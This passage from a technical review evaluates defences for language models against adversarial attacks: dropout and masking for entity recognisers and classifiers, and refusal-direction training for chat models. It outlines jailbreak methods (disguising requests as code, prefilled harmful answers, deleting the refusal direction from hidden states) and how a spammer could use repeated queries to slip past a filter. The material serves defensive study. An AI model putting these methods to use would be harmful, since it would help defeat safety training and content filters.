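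For a success rate *a* measured on *n* sentences, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). In English, that is 0.66 points for the undefended model and 0.68 for the model with 30% dropout. The standard error of the difference is √(0.66² + 0.68²), or about 0.94 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 1.8 points. The same calculation for the other rows gives these changes from the undefended model, in percentage points:

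| Training | English change | Chinese change |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, *p* = 0.3 | −3.0 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 2.0 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.5 | −2.4 ± 1.8 | −0.8 ± 2.0 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.8 | +1.9 ± 1.8 | −5.1 ± 2.1 |
| Weight perturbation | −2.8 ± 1.8 | +2.9 ± 1.9 |

Both models were tested on the same sentences, but the calculation treats them as if each had its own set, so the true margins are probably somewhat narrower.

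By this estimate, the English gains at dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and the Chinese gain at 0.8 are larger than sampling error would usually produce. The Chinese changes at the two recommended rates are well within the margin of error, and the change at 0.3 amounts to about five sentences.

Training is a second source of random variation. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes things like the initial values of the labelling layer and the order of the training examples. Training the same model twice with different seeds will give different results. Yang and colleagues report one figure per setting and no repeated runs, so their results don't show how large this effect was.

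Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, trained hundreds of entity recognisers in pairs that differed only in the random seed. The median gap in F1 within a pair was 0.38 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08. They used an older type of network, so the figures may not transfer exactly to BERT. Still, dropout lowered F1 in English by 0.4 and 0.5 points, which is about what a change of seed could produce. This supports the claim that moderate dropout does little harm on clean text.

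Attack success could vary more or less than F1 between runs. The 3-point English gain would fall short of the usual 95% standard if the success rate had a standard deviation between runs of only about 0.85 points. The 5.1-point Chinese gain would fall short if the standard deviation were about 1.7 points.

Those are plausible amounts of variation for a fine-tuned language model:

- *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found a standard deviation of 0.80 points when the same small BERT learned to recognise paraphrases. Most of that was luck on the particular test set, and the estimate for the models' underlying quality was only 0.21 points.
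- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 on one language-understanding task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.
- Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a much newer model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect of data or training method that they had measured.

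None of these studies measured attack success on entity recognition, so they can't establish whether dropout protects it. But they show why a 3-point gain from a single run is weak evidence. The English gain may be real, but confirming it would take several runs per setting. Reporting three dropout rates on the same test set and then favouring the better ones also makes the defence look a little stronger than it is.

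### Hiding the words works better in English

Yang and colleagues also tried a second defence, which acts on the encoder's input. They replaced boundary words in the training text with mask tokens, again with probability *p*, instead of dropping those words' hidden states at the encoder's output. They compared this defence with three other ways of training the same BERT model.

Two of those add deliberately harmful disturbances during training. *FreeLB* (2019) adds them to the word embeddings, and ASA, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, disturbs the attention weights. The third, the most obvious remedy, is to train on a mixture of ordinary sentences and successful attacks, with the inserted word labelled as not an entity.

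| Training | English attack success | English F1 | Chinese attack success | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.2 | 89.2 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| Masked words, *p* = 0.3 | 63.7 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| Masked words, *p* = 0.5 | 67.7 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 83.6 |
| Masked words, *p* = 0.8 | 69.8 | 83.1 | 71.5 | 63.0 |
| FreeLB (disturbs embeddings) | 70.5 | 89.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| ASA (disturbs attention) | 72.2 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
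| Attack examples | 68.6 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 84.1 |

In English, masking 30% of boundary words cut attack success by 9.5 points, about three times as much as the best hidden-state dropout, with exactly the same F1 of 88.8. This gain is about ten times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be a fluke of the test set or the seed. (Oddly, Yang and colleagues recommend a masking rate of 0.5, although 0.3 did better in English on both measures.)

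A plausible reason for the difference is that masking happens before the encoder runs and hidden-state dropout happens after. When a mask token replaces "Fischer" in the input, the whole encoder has to learn to recognise the person from "Paul" and the rest of the sentence. By the time dropout is applied, attention has already copied information about "Fischer" into the hidden states of the surrounding words, so training does much less to reduce the encoder's reliance on that word.

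If this is right, masking should help in Chinese too, but at moderate rates it doesn't. At a rate of 0.3, attack success was 1.6 points higher than without a defence, and at 0.5 it was practically unchanged. At 0.8 it fell by 14 points, but this isn't a success because F1 also fell, from 85.0 to 63.0. A model that misses many entities leaves the attacker fewer boundary words to insert, so part of the fall in attack success may simply reflect poor entity recognition.

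FreeLB's results are closer to those of hidden-state dropout. In English, it reduced attack success to 70.5%, compared with 70.2% for the best dropout setting, and its F1 was 0.7 points higher. Neither method helped in Chinese at its recommended settings. On these figures, there is little reason to prefer dropout except that it is simpler and takes less compute.

Training on attack examples showed the opposite pattern to masking. In Chinese, it cut attack success by 7.8 points, more than any hidden-state dropout setting did, and lowered F1 by only 0.9 points. In English, it lowered F1 by 13.8 points, though Yang and colleagues describe this loss as not substantial. Inconsistent labels may explain some of the loss. The training data marks "Fischer" as a person in one place and as an ordinary word in another, so the model may become less likely to recognise names in general.

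### Have later studies tested it again?

A version of the paper appeared in 2024 at LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference. No one else seems to have replicated the dropout experiment, and other work on protecting entity recognisers has mostly involved changing the training text.

Lin and colleagues tested an earlier defence, the one most similar to masking, which replaces the letters of entity names in the training text with random ones to force a model to rely on context. Under RockNER's entity swaps, this raised the F1 of their RoBERTa-based recogniser from 63.4 to 66.3, and F1 on clean text rose slightly, from 92.4 to 92.6. When the attack also changed the surrounding words, the gain shrank to 1.5 points. Training on text with entities swapped for others from the training data helped less, and training on sentences spliced from halves of different ones made the model more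 vulnerable.

Training on attacks also appeared to work better in another study than in Yang and colleagues' English test. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues attacked a BERT recogniser by replacing the words that mattered most to its predictions, then trained it on the altered text. Its F1 under attack improved by about 18% on OntoNotes and 8% on a smaller news collection. The method may have worked better because the attack replaces words with plausible alternatives and keeps the labels the same, so the model doesn't have to learn that a familiar name is sometimes not a name. However, the two studies used different attacks and measures.

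*Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (2023) targets the words most informative for recognising an entity, and reports stronger attacks than earlier methods on three collections of text. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a phishing detector that uses an entity recogniser to pick out identities and action phrases in emails, and tests that recogniser against attacks such as deliberate misspellings. An attacker who hid a company's name from the recogniser might get a fraudulent email past the detector.

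## Does it help to choose which parts of the hidden state to drop in training?

Ordinary dropout chooses what to drop at random. Yang and colleagues tried dropping hidden states only at entity boundaries. Others have dropped whole stretches of a sentence, the units a model relies on most, or the part of a chat model's hidden states that leads it to refuse harmful requests.

Choosing which parts to drop helps most clearly in chat models, where researchers ran real attacks and in several cases cut the attack success rate from over 80% to almost nothing. The older methods improved accuracy on clean or unfamiliar text, but their inventors did not test them against attacks.

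### What blind dropout achieves

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, compared ordinary dropout with a more direct remedy. Their network, an older design that scans a sentence a few words at a time, summarises the text in one hidden vector *h* of 384 units. One version learned with dropout on that vector, at rates of 30%, 50% or 70%. Another learned with a penalty added to the training loss *L*:

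*L* + *λ* × ‖∂*L*/∂*h*‖₂

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖ ‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The penalty is large when a small shift in the hidden vector would change the loss a lot, so training pushes the model to be less sensitive to such shifts.

The test replaced up to 30% of the words, chosen at random, with a blank symbol. At 30%, the best dropout rate raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points across four datasets, and the best penalty setting raised it by 0.2 to 1.7. Both helped more when the network learned from film reviews and then labelled product reviews, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.6% with dropout and to 72.0% with the penalty. These experiments tested noise and unfamiliar data, not attacks, in which an attacker would choose words deliberately.

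Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, did run a real attack, on classifiers built on a public set of word vectors. Their attacker queries the target to learn how strongly 1,000 words push it towards each label, then trains a small model to estimate the same for other words. The attacker then replaces up to 20% of a text's words with near neighbours that favour the wrong label, without querying the target again.

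Training with 50% dropout did not stop the attacks. On film reviews, their success rate rose from 95% to 96.7%. On fake news detection, the average success rate fell from 80% to 76.9%, but only because attacks that made real news look fake succeeded less often (75.7%, down from 89.3%). Attacks that made fake news look real succeeded more often (78.1%, up from 70.5%), so dropout may just have shifted the model towards labelling news as real.

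Pal and Tople blame features that predict the label without being a good reason for it. For example, the word "Wikileaks" is more common in fake news than in real news. This pattern also holds in the test data, whereas dropout discourages patterns that hold only in the training data.

### Dropping a stretch of the sentence

In *HiddenCut* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the complaint about ordinary dropout is that its gaps are too easy to fill. If a few units of one word's hidden state vanish, attention can recover much of the same information from neighbouring words. HiddenCut removes several neighbours together:

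1. In each layer, it averages how much attention each token receives from the others.
2. It picks a starting token at random from the 40% that receive the most.
3. It sets the whole vectors of that token and the ones after it to zero, over a span of 10% of the sentence, and stops other tokens from attending to them.
4. It repeats this in every layer, with a new choice each time.

In a 40-token sentence, the starting token comes from the top 16 and the span covers four tokens. Each token has 768 hidden units, so dropping the span removes 3,072 of the 30,720 units at each layer.

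The training loss has three equally weighted parts: the ordinary loss on the intact sentence, the ordinary loss on its cut versions, and a consistency loss that measures how far each cut version's prediction is from the average of all the predictions. If the model assigns a 90% probability to "positive" for an intact review but only 70% for a cut version, the consistency loss penalizes the difference even though both predicted labels are right.

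Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa this way and compared it with RoBERTa trained with ordinary dropout, and with Span Cutoff, which removes spans from the input instead of the hidden states. On eight standard language tasks, the average score rose from 86.3 with ordinary dropout to 87.3 with Span Cutoff and 87.8 with HiddenCut. They then tested the same models on five harder datasets without further training (accuracy in per cent):

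| Test set | Ordinary dropout | Span Cutoff | HiddenCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited by researchers | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| Film reviews edited by crowd workers | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Misleading paraphrases | 38.4 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Inference with misleading word overlap | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| Inference examples written to fool BERT | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 |

The gains are consistent, but some of the tests are small. The first has 588 reviews, so its 3.2-point gain has a margin of error of about 4 points by the standard-error formula used for entity recognition. The word-overlap test has 30,000 examples, so its 3.4-point gain is much too large to be sampling error. The test in the last row is the closest to an attack, because people wrote its examples to defeat a particular model. Even HiddenCut scores about the same on it as random guessing among three labels.

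The edited reviews also test nearly the opposite of what TextFooler tests. In one pair, "I would rate 8 stars out of 10" becomes "8 stars out of 20", which reverses the right answer. Ordinary RoBERTa still labelled the second version positive, while the HiddenCut model labelled it correctly. A word-substitution attack such as TextFooler is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, so the model's label should stay the same. Doing well on the edited reviews therefore does not guarantee resistance to such attacks.

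Dropping high-attention spans helped slightly more than dropping random ones. On a sentiment task, accuracy was 94.8% with ordinary dropout, 95.4% with random spans and 95.8% with high-attention spans. On a question-answering task, it was 92.8%, 93.5% and 93.7%. Training with random spans therefore achieved most of the gain over ordinary dropout. Some of the gain may come from the consistency loss, which Chen and colleagues did not test separately.

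### Searching for the worst units to lose

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward from each word to the next. In *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Park, Song and colleagues (2019) applied the same dropout mask to this state at every word. They searched for the mask that changed the network's output most, within a set limit, instead of choosing one at random. In one experiment, the limit was 3% of 100 units.

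There are 161,700 ways to choose three units out of 100, too many to try at every training step. The method instead computes the gradient of the output change with respect to each entry of the mask, which estimates how much dropping that unit would change the output. It then flips the most influential entries, up to a set limit. A slower version flips half the allowed number, recomputes the gradients and then flips the rest. Training penalises the gap between the network's normal output and its output under this mask. Since a maximum is never below an average, a small worst-case gap also guarantees a small average gap for random masks within the same limit.

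The test error rates, in per cent, are averages over five runs:

| Training | Film reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden-state dropout | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Random dropout | 7.04 | 6.11 |
| Random dropout with a consistency penalty | 6.35 | 5.79 |
| Worst-case dropout | 6.01 | 5.60 |
| Worst-case shifts of the word embeddings | 5.91 | 5.61 |

On film reviews, adding a consistency penalty produced about two-thirds of the improvement over random dropout, and searching for the worst mask produced the rest. HiddenCut's results show much the same pattern. All of these figures are for clean text.

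A smaller experiment on handwritten digits fits the idea that dropout can spread a decision over many units. Park and colleagues recorded which units the search picked during training. In networks trained with random dropout, it repeatedly picked certain units. After worst-case training, its picks were spread evenly, and the networks were also more robust to losing those units. Ordinary dropout did not produce this spread in BERT, where two units remained critical. But the digit network had only 100 units, and the attack was a search over masks rather than a person's edits to text.

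### Why random noise misses

Latent adversarial training shifts hidden states instead of dropping parts of them. It finds the small shift in a hidden layer that raises the loss most, then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared this with training on random shifts of the same size.

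Casper and colleagues trained a text classifier to spot descriptions of people being injured, shifting the hidden state at the third of its 24 layers during training. They tested it on passages that people had written to fool earlier classifiers, and varied the size of the shifts to measure the trade-off between accuracy on clean text and on these misleading passages. Worst-case shifts gave the best results where the two accuracies were most evenly balanced, but they did not beat random shifts everywhere. On images, worst-case shifts gave the best results along the whole trade-off. The researchers also trained a Llama 2 chat model to stop producing undesirable text, but they did not test it against jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's safety training.

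Training with random noise can prepare a model poorly for an attack because little of the noise falls along the direction an attacker would choose. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random shift of length *e* typically moves a point by about *e*/√*d* along any one direction. Llama 2's smallest chat model has 4,096 units per hidden state, so a random shift typically moves the state about 1/64 as far in a given direction as a shift of the same length aimed in that direction.

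The same is true of dropout. At a rate of 10%, dropout typically changes a hidden state by about a third of its length, but the change along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 units is only about 0.5% of that length. If the model's tendency to refuse a request depended on a component that makes up 10% of the length, dropout would typically change that component by about 5% and almost never remove it.

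### Removing the direction that makes a model refuse

Chat models seem to have such a direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's hidden states over 500 harmful requests and over 500 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is called the refusal direction.

Yu and colleagues then studied four kinds of jailbreak, from hand-written templates to automated searches. All four moved the hidden states of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction, so the model represented the requests as less harmful. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working, which showed that the attacks depended on suppressing it. Their defence, ReFAT, removes this component during training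 and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without it.

Removing a direction is similar to dropping a unit, except that the direction can run across every unit. If *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

*h′* = *h* − (*r*·*h*)*r*

Suppose *h* is (10, 5) and *r* is (0.6, 0.8). The product *r*·*h* is 10, so *h′* is (10 − 6, 5 − 8), or (4, −3). Both numbers change, and *h′* has no component along *r*. Dropping the first unit instead would give (0, 5), which still has a component of 4 along *r*.

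Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the removal random, which brings it closer to dropout. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes one refusal direction in advance. Each training step selects each layer with probability *p*, then removes the direction from each token in the selected layers with probability *p*. At their preferred setting of 50%, a given token at a given layer loses the direction a quarter of the time. The method does not rescale to compensate.

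The training data included 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 4,000 ordinary conversations, and 500 requests that sound harmful but aren't. Some examples began the answer with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, to teach the model to break off and refuse. Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

These are the attack success rates, in per cent, before and after DeepRefusal:

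| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 7.0 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 82.8 → 1.5 | 10.6 → 0.0 |
| Request disguised as code | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| Automated search for added text | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| Harmful answer already begun | 86.8 → 0.4 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
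| Refusal direction removed | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | not reported | 78.9 → 0.0 |

In the last row, the attacker computes a new refusal direction from the defended model and deletes it from the hidden states. This attack still worked more than a third of the time on Llama 2. The other clear failure was on Mistral, where disguising a request as code worked 73.5% of the time. A rival defence that disrupts harmful hidden states cut that rate to 15.4%.

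### How much of the gain comes from removing the direction?

The random removal and the special training examples could each explain the improvement. Xie and colleagues separated them by varying *p* on Llama 3 while keeping the data the same. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused, and all figures are percentages:

| *p* | Disguised as code | Automated search | Direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
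|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Random removal matters, since the automated search's success rate fell from 50% to 2% as *p* rose from 0 to 0.5. But it also needs the training examples in which answers start badly and then turn into refusals. When Xie and colleagues left these out, the automated search again succeeded 50% of the time, and attacks that began the harmful answer for the model succeeded 83.7% of the time.

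The randomness itself adds no protection. Removing the direction every time stopped the attacks at least as well as removing it at random, but the model then refused half of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious. Perhaps a model trained without the direction learns cruder rules, such as refusing any request that contains an alarming word. Leaving the direction in place most of the time seems to limit this.

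The choice of direction matters as well. When training removed a separate direction for each layer, attacks that delete the refusal direction still succeeded 77.4% of the time. When the directions were recomputed during training, as in ReFAT, the attacks succeeded 75.8% of the time. Both rates are close to the 77.7% for training without removal. The experiment did not include a run with a randomly chosen direction, or with ordinary dropout at a similar strength, which would directly measure the value of targeting.

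DeepRefusal mostly preserved the models' ordinary abilities. Llama 3's score went from 63.8 to 63.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 75.4 to 72.4 on school mathematics problems. Its conversation rating dropped more noticeably, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and all four models lost between 0.4 and 1.0 points on that measure. Most of that loss probably comes from the fine-tuning data. Training on the same data without removing the direction gave Llama 3 a rating of 6.28, and the other three models slightly lower ratings than DeepRefusal did.

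### Masking selected units

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) object that ReFAT treats all units as equally important. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones and records the difference in each unit's value between the two. It selects the units whose difference varies least from pair to pair. During training, it subtracts the average difference from those units only, which makes a harmful request look harmless there, and the model has to refuse anyway. The method's "mask" marks which units to shift and does not set them to zero.

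Low variance is a questionable sign of importance. Suppose one unit differs by 2 on average, with a variance of 1, and another always stays near zero, with a variance of 0.01. The method ranks the second unit higher, although it contains almost no information about harm. Dividing each unit's average difference by its standard deviation would avoid this. The method also worked best when it kept around 80% of the units, so the best setting was not very selective.

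The results on Llama 3 8B, in per cent, allow a comparison with other ways of disturbing hidden states. The first column averages five attacks, and the second gives the hardest of them, an adaptive attack that searches for prompts using feedback from the model:

| Training | Average attack success | Adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
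| Worst-case latent shifts | 25.6 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Worst-case shifts towards a chosen harmful answer | 6.1 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 22.5 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 6.3 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

LATPC stopped about as many attacks as the best worst-case method and refused fewer harmless requests. Elsewhere, Yi and colleagues give LATPC's refusal rate as 36.2%, which would shrink that advantage. Its MMLU score was 63.1, up from 62.6 before training.

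However, the masked training is only partly responsible for these results. LATPC also adjusts hidden states when the model answers, moving requests that look only superficially harmful closer to harmless ones. Without this step, the adaptive attack succeeded 67.9% of the time on Llama 3. Training therefore lowered the rate by 24 percentage points, and the adjustment lowered it by another 54. On Mistral, however, the adjustment raised the rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. It is unclear why a step meant to reduce needless refusals would block attacks on one model and help them on another.

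The benefit also depended on the requests and the model. On a second collection of harmful requests, the adaptive attack still succeeded against the same Llama 3 model 63% of the time, down from 76% with no defence. On Qwen2 7B, the rate fell only from 88.7% to 79.2%.

### Training more than one way to refuse

Removing a single direction in training could leave the model dependent on a new one. Coalson and Hong (2026) criticise both ReFAT and DeepRefusal for this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. The attack on Llama 2 that computed a new direction from the defended model supports their criticism, since it succeeded 36.9% of the time.

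Their own method finds a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next such direction, removes both, and trains again. After several rounds, the model should have several separate ways to refuse, and an attacker would have to disable all of them at once.

Coalson and Hong tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on five models. The average attack success rate was 1.6%, a reduction of 90% to 97% depending on the model. The models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, more than under any other defence of comparable strength.

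*Mask2Shield* (2026) is closer to literal dropout, except that it doesn't choose units at random. It sets the units that matter most for safety to zero while the model learns to refuse harmful requests, so the model has to refuse using the remaining units. The method is meant to defend against an attacker who has the model's parameters and disables safety-related units.

A model may also learn several ways to refuse without any dropout. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small open model and linked its fragile refusals to training examples that nearly all begin the same way. Training on refusals with more varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to remove. If this holds for larger models, better training data could provide some of the benefit of targeted dropping.

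### What targeting assumes about the attacker

Targeted dropping prepares a model for attacks on specific parts of its hidden state, whereas random dropout prepares it for accidental damage. Targeting is useful only if the defender has guessed correctly what attackers will target. For jailbreaks, defenders had good evidence to guide that guess, because Yu and colleagues had found that very different attacks suppressed the same direction. The failure against disguised code on Mistral suggests that some attacks succeed in some other way.

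The guess also has to hold after attackers learn about the defence, and some of the tests allow for this. The automated search ran against the defended models. Xie and colleagues also tried deleting refusal directions built in other ways, and these deletions succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on Llama 3. But an attacker who can edit hidden states must have the model's parameters, and could also retrain the model to stop refusing altogether. Xie and colleagues left retraining attacks out of their study.

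It is also unclear whether the approach would carry over to word-substitution attacks on classifiers. A chat model can learn a second way to refuse because the right response to every harmful training request is the same. In a sentiment classifier, the most important direction in the hidden states may be the one that separates positive from negative reviews, and removing it would remove information the classifier needs along with the weakness. A defender would first have to find something in the hidden states that TextFooler's substitutions reliably disturb and that the classifier does not need.

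## Does leaving dropout on at test time protect a text classifier?

Leaving dropout on at test time usually protects a text classifier, but the amount of protection varies widely. Shen and colleagues ran the most extensive test, with three attacks on each of seven combinations of model and dataset. Leaving dropout on lowered the attack success rate in 18 of the 21 comparisons. The changes ranged from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 7.

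The researchers were mainly testing their own defence, dynamic attention, and included dropout for comparison. They tried only the 10% dropout rate used to train BERT. Wang and colleagues got more protection from higher rates on images, so dropout may protect text classifiers better than these results suggest.

### What Shen and colleagues tested

Most of the experiments used the larger version of BERT to label Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Shen and colleagues adapted it to this task in three ways:

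- **Fine-tuning** updates all 336 million of the model's parameters.
- **Prefix-tuning** leaves those parameters alone and learns some extra vectors for every layer.
- **Prompt-tuning** also leaves them alone, and learns only a few extra token embeddings that go in front of the text.

They also tested GPT-2 on the Amazon reviews, and fine-tuned BERT models on toxic tweets and on spam in the Enron email collection. They then ran the BERT model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews on Yelp business reviews, to test it on unfamiliar text.

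The experiments used every source of dropout in the BERT models. Besides hidden-state dropout, BERT has attention dropout, which zeroes some of the attention weights (*Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks*, 2021). The experiments don't separate the two, so some of the effect may come from attention dropout.

The attacks were TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS. (Shen and colleagues describe PWWS as choosing synonyms with word vectors, although the standard version uses WordNet, so it is unclear which version they ran.)

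### Results against query attacks

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, without dropout and then with it. The last column gives the average number of queries for TextFooler.

| Model and texts | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS | TextFooler queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, Amazon | 38.1 → 35.8 | 47.5 → 45.2 | 61.3 → 45.1 | 379 → 745 |
| Prefix-tuned BERT, Amazon | 66.7 → 47.6 | 78.5 → 53.2 | 88.2 → 55.2 | 270 → 684 |
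| Prompt-tuned BERT, Amazon | 63.1 → 64.5 | 77.7 → 75.2 | 84.6 → 71.2 | 296 → 435 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 60.5 → 47.7 | 75.9 → 54.8 | 83.1 → 51.9 | 248 → 646 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Yelp | 49.3 → 41.9 | 60.6 → 54.4 | 75.0 → 60.9 | 545 → 984 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Enron | 32.3 → 13.2 | 44.0 → 14.2 | 43.6 → 11.2 | 1,707 → 2,746 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Twitter | 32.1 → 36.3 | 41.7 → 49.2 | 54.9 → 53.8 | 116 → 157 |

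With fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews, dropout nearly doubled the number of queries TextFooler made but barely changed its success rate. Hoang and colleagues had seen a similar jump in queries with Gaussian noise. Dropout worked much better against PWWS, whose success rate fell by 16 points. Perhaps this is because PWWS orders its word swaps using two noisy measurements for each word instead of one. Clean accuracy was practically the same, at 93.0% without dropout and 93.2% with it.

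TextFooler was also fairly weak here even against an undefended fine-tuned BERT, failing on more than half of the Amazon reviews it tried. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, had used it to cut accuracy below 15% on almost every dataset. One reason may be Shen and colleagues' 60% confidence requirement, which is harder to meet than just flipping the label.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Shen and colleagues report using 1,000 texts per experiment. On Amazon, fine-tuned BERT labels 930 of these correctly, which leaves 930 to attack. With that many texts, the standard-error formula used for entity recognition gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points for the difference between two success rates near 50%.

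The true sample may have been smaller. A sample of 500 texts could produce each of the 15 undefended success rates on Amazon and Twitter. For example, TextFooler's 47.53% matches 221 successes out of 465. If the sample had been 1,000, only about half of the 15 rates should also be possible with 500 texts. With 500 texts, the margin grows to about 6.4 points.

On either number, TextFooler's fall from 47.5% to 45.2% could easily be due to chance. Its rise on Twitter, from 41.7% to 49.2%, is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The falls of 20 or 30 points on Enron, GPT-2 and prefix-tuned BERT are far too large for sampling error to explain.

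### Why did it help so much more on emails than on tweets?

Text length may be part of the answer. Longer texts have more words to rank and replace, so the number of queries an attack needs against an undefended model is a rough guide to length. For fine-tuned BERT, the datasets line up like this:

| Texts | TextFooler queries without dropout | Change in TextFooler success with dropout |
|---|---|---|
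| Twitter | 116 | +7.5 points |
| Amazon | 379 | −2.4 points |
| Yelp | 545 | −6.2 points |
| Enron | 1,707 | −29.8 points |

TextBugger's results are in the same order, which fits the earlier argument that noise disrupts word rankings more in longer texts. Rankings matter less in a short tweet, where the attacker can try most words anyway.

The comparison covers only four datasets, though, and they differ in more than length. Length also can't explain why dropout cut TextFooler's success on Amazon by 25 points with prefix-tuning but by only 2 with fine-tuning.

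### One lucky error counts as a success

Test-time dropout confuses the attacker, but it also gives the model another chance to mislabel the text on every query. The attack stops at the first wrong label with more than 60% confidence, even if the model would have labelled the same text correctly with the next dropout mask.

Small chances of error add up over a long attack. If every query had an independent 0.1% chance of producing such an error, 745 queries would have a 53% chance of producing at least one. Real attacks are less uniform. For instance, the queries that TextFooler uses to rank words don't count as attempts, and some edited texts are much closer to fooling the model than others. But the example shows how an attack could reach a high success rate without finding many texts that reliably fool the model.

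In their dynamic transfer attack, Shen and colleagues took the texts that had fooled the dropout model and sent them to the same model again, with a new random draw of dropout. For fine-tuned BERT on the Amazon dataset, only 26.3% of TextFooler's texts succeeded a second time.

That 26.3% is a share of the texts that had already succeeded once. TextFooler found such a text for 45.2% of the reviews it attacked, so about 12% of attacked reviews (0.452 × 0.263) yielded a text that succeeded twice. Without dropout, a text that succeeds once will always succeed, so the comparable figure is 47.5%. Dropout therefore barely changed how often TextFooler succeeded once, but it cut the share of reviews with a repeated success by three-quarters.

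The same calculation gives these percentages of attacked texts for TextFooler in the other settings. In the last column, the attacker developed the texts on a copy of the model without dropout.

| Model and texts | No dropout | Dropout, one success | Dropout, two successes | Made on a noise-free copy, then beats dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, Amazon | 48 | 45 | 12 | 22 |
| Prefix-tuned BERT, Amazon | 78 | 53 | 13 | 44 |
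| Prompt-tuned BERT, Amazon | 78 | 75 | 11 | 37 |
| GPT-2, Amazon | 76 | 55 | 8 | 32 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Yelp | 61 | 54 | 15 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Enron | 44 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, Twitter | 42 | 49 | 24 | 29 |

Two of the defence's worst results look much better if an attack counts only when its text fools the model twice. With prompt-tuning, TextFooler beat the dropout model on 75% of reviews, but found a text that fooled it twice for only 11%. On Twitter, dropout appeared to make the model easier to attack, but the share of examples with two successes was 24%, compared with 42% for the undefended model. Chance errors probably account for much of the apparent failure in both cases.

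Shen and colleagues explain the Twitter result in a related way. They count a random model as robust on a text only if it gets the text right in every possible draw, so adding randomness can only shrink the set of texts on which it is robust. In a separate test, they made 500 copies of each of 200 Amazon reviews by adding noise to the embeddings of some tokens, and counted a review as robust only if the model labelled all 500 copies correctly. The dropout model kept 83% of the original model's robustness on average. This test is harsh for a random model, since one unlucky draw in 500 is enough to fail it.

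The relevant count depends on how the attacker uses the text. Suppose a spammer tests versions of an email on a filter until one gets through. If the test emails go to real victims, a single error by the filter puts spam in someone's inbox, so a figure like the 45% applies. If the spammer tests on a private account and then sends the successful version to other people, the filter uses a new random dropout mask for each delivery. On the Amazon figures, only about a quarter of those deliveries would get through.

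An attacker could also achieve more than the 12%. TextFooler stopped at its first success, but an attacker who wanted a text that works reliably could have checked each success and kept searching. An attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly may need only one submission to work.

### Attacks developed on a noise-free copy

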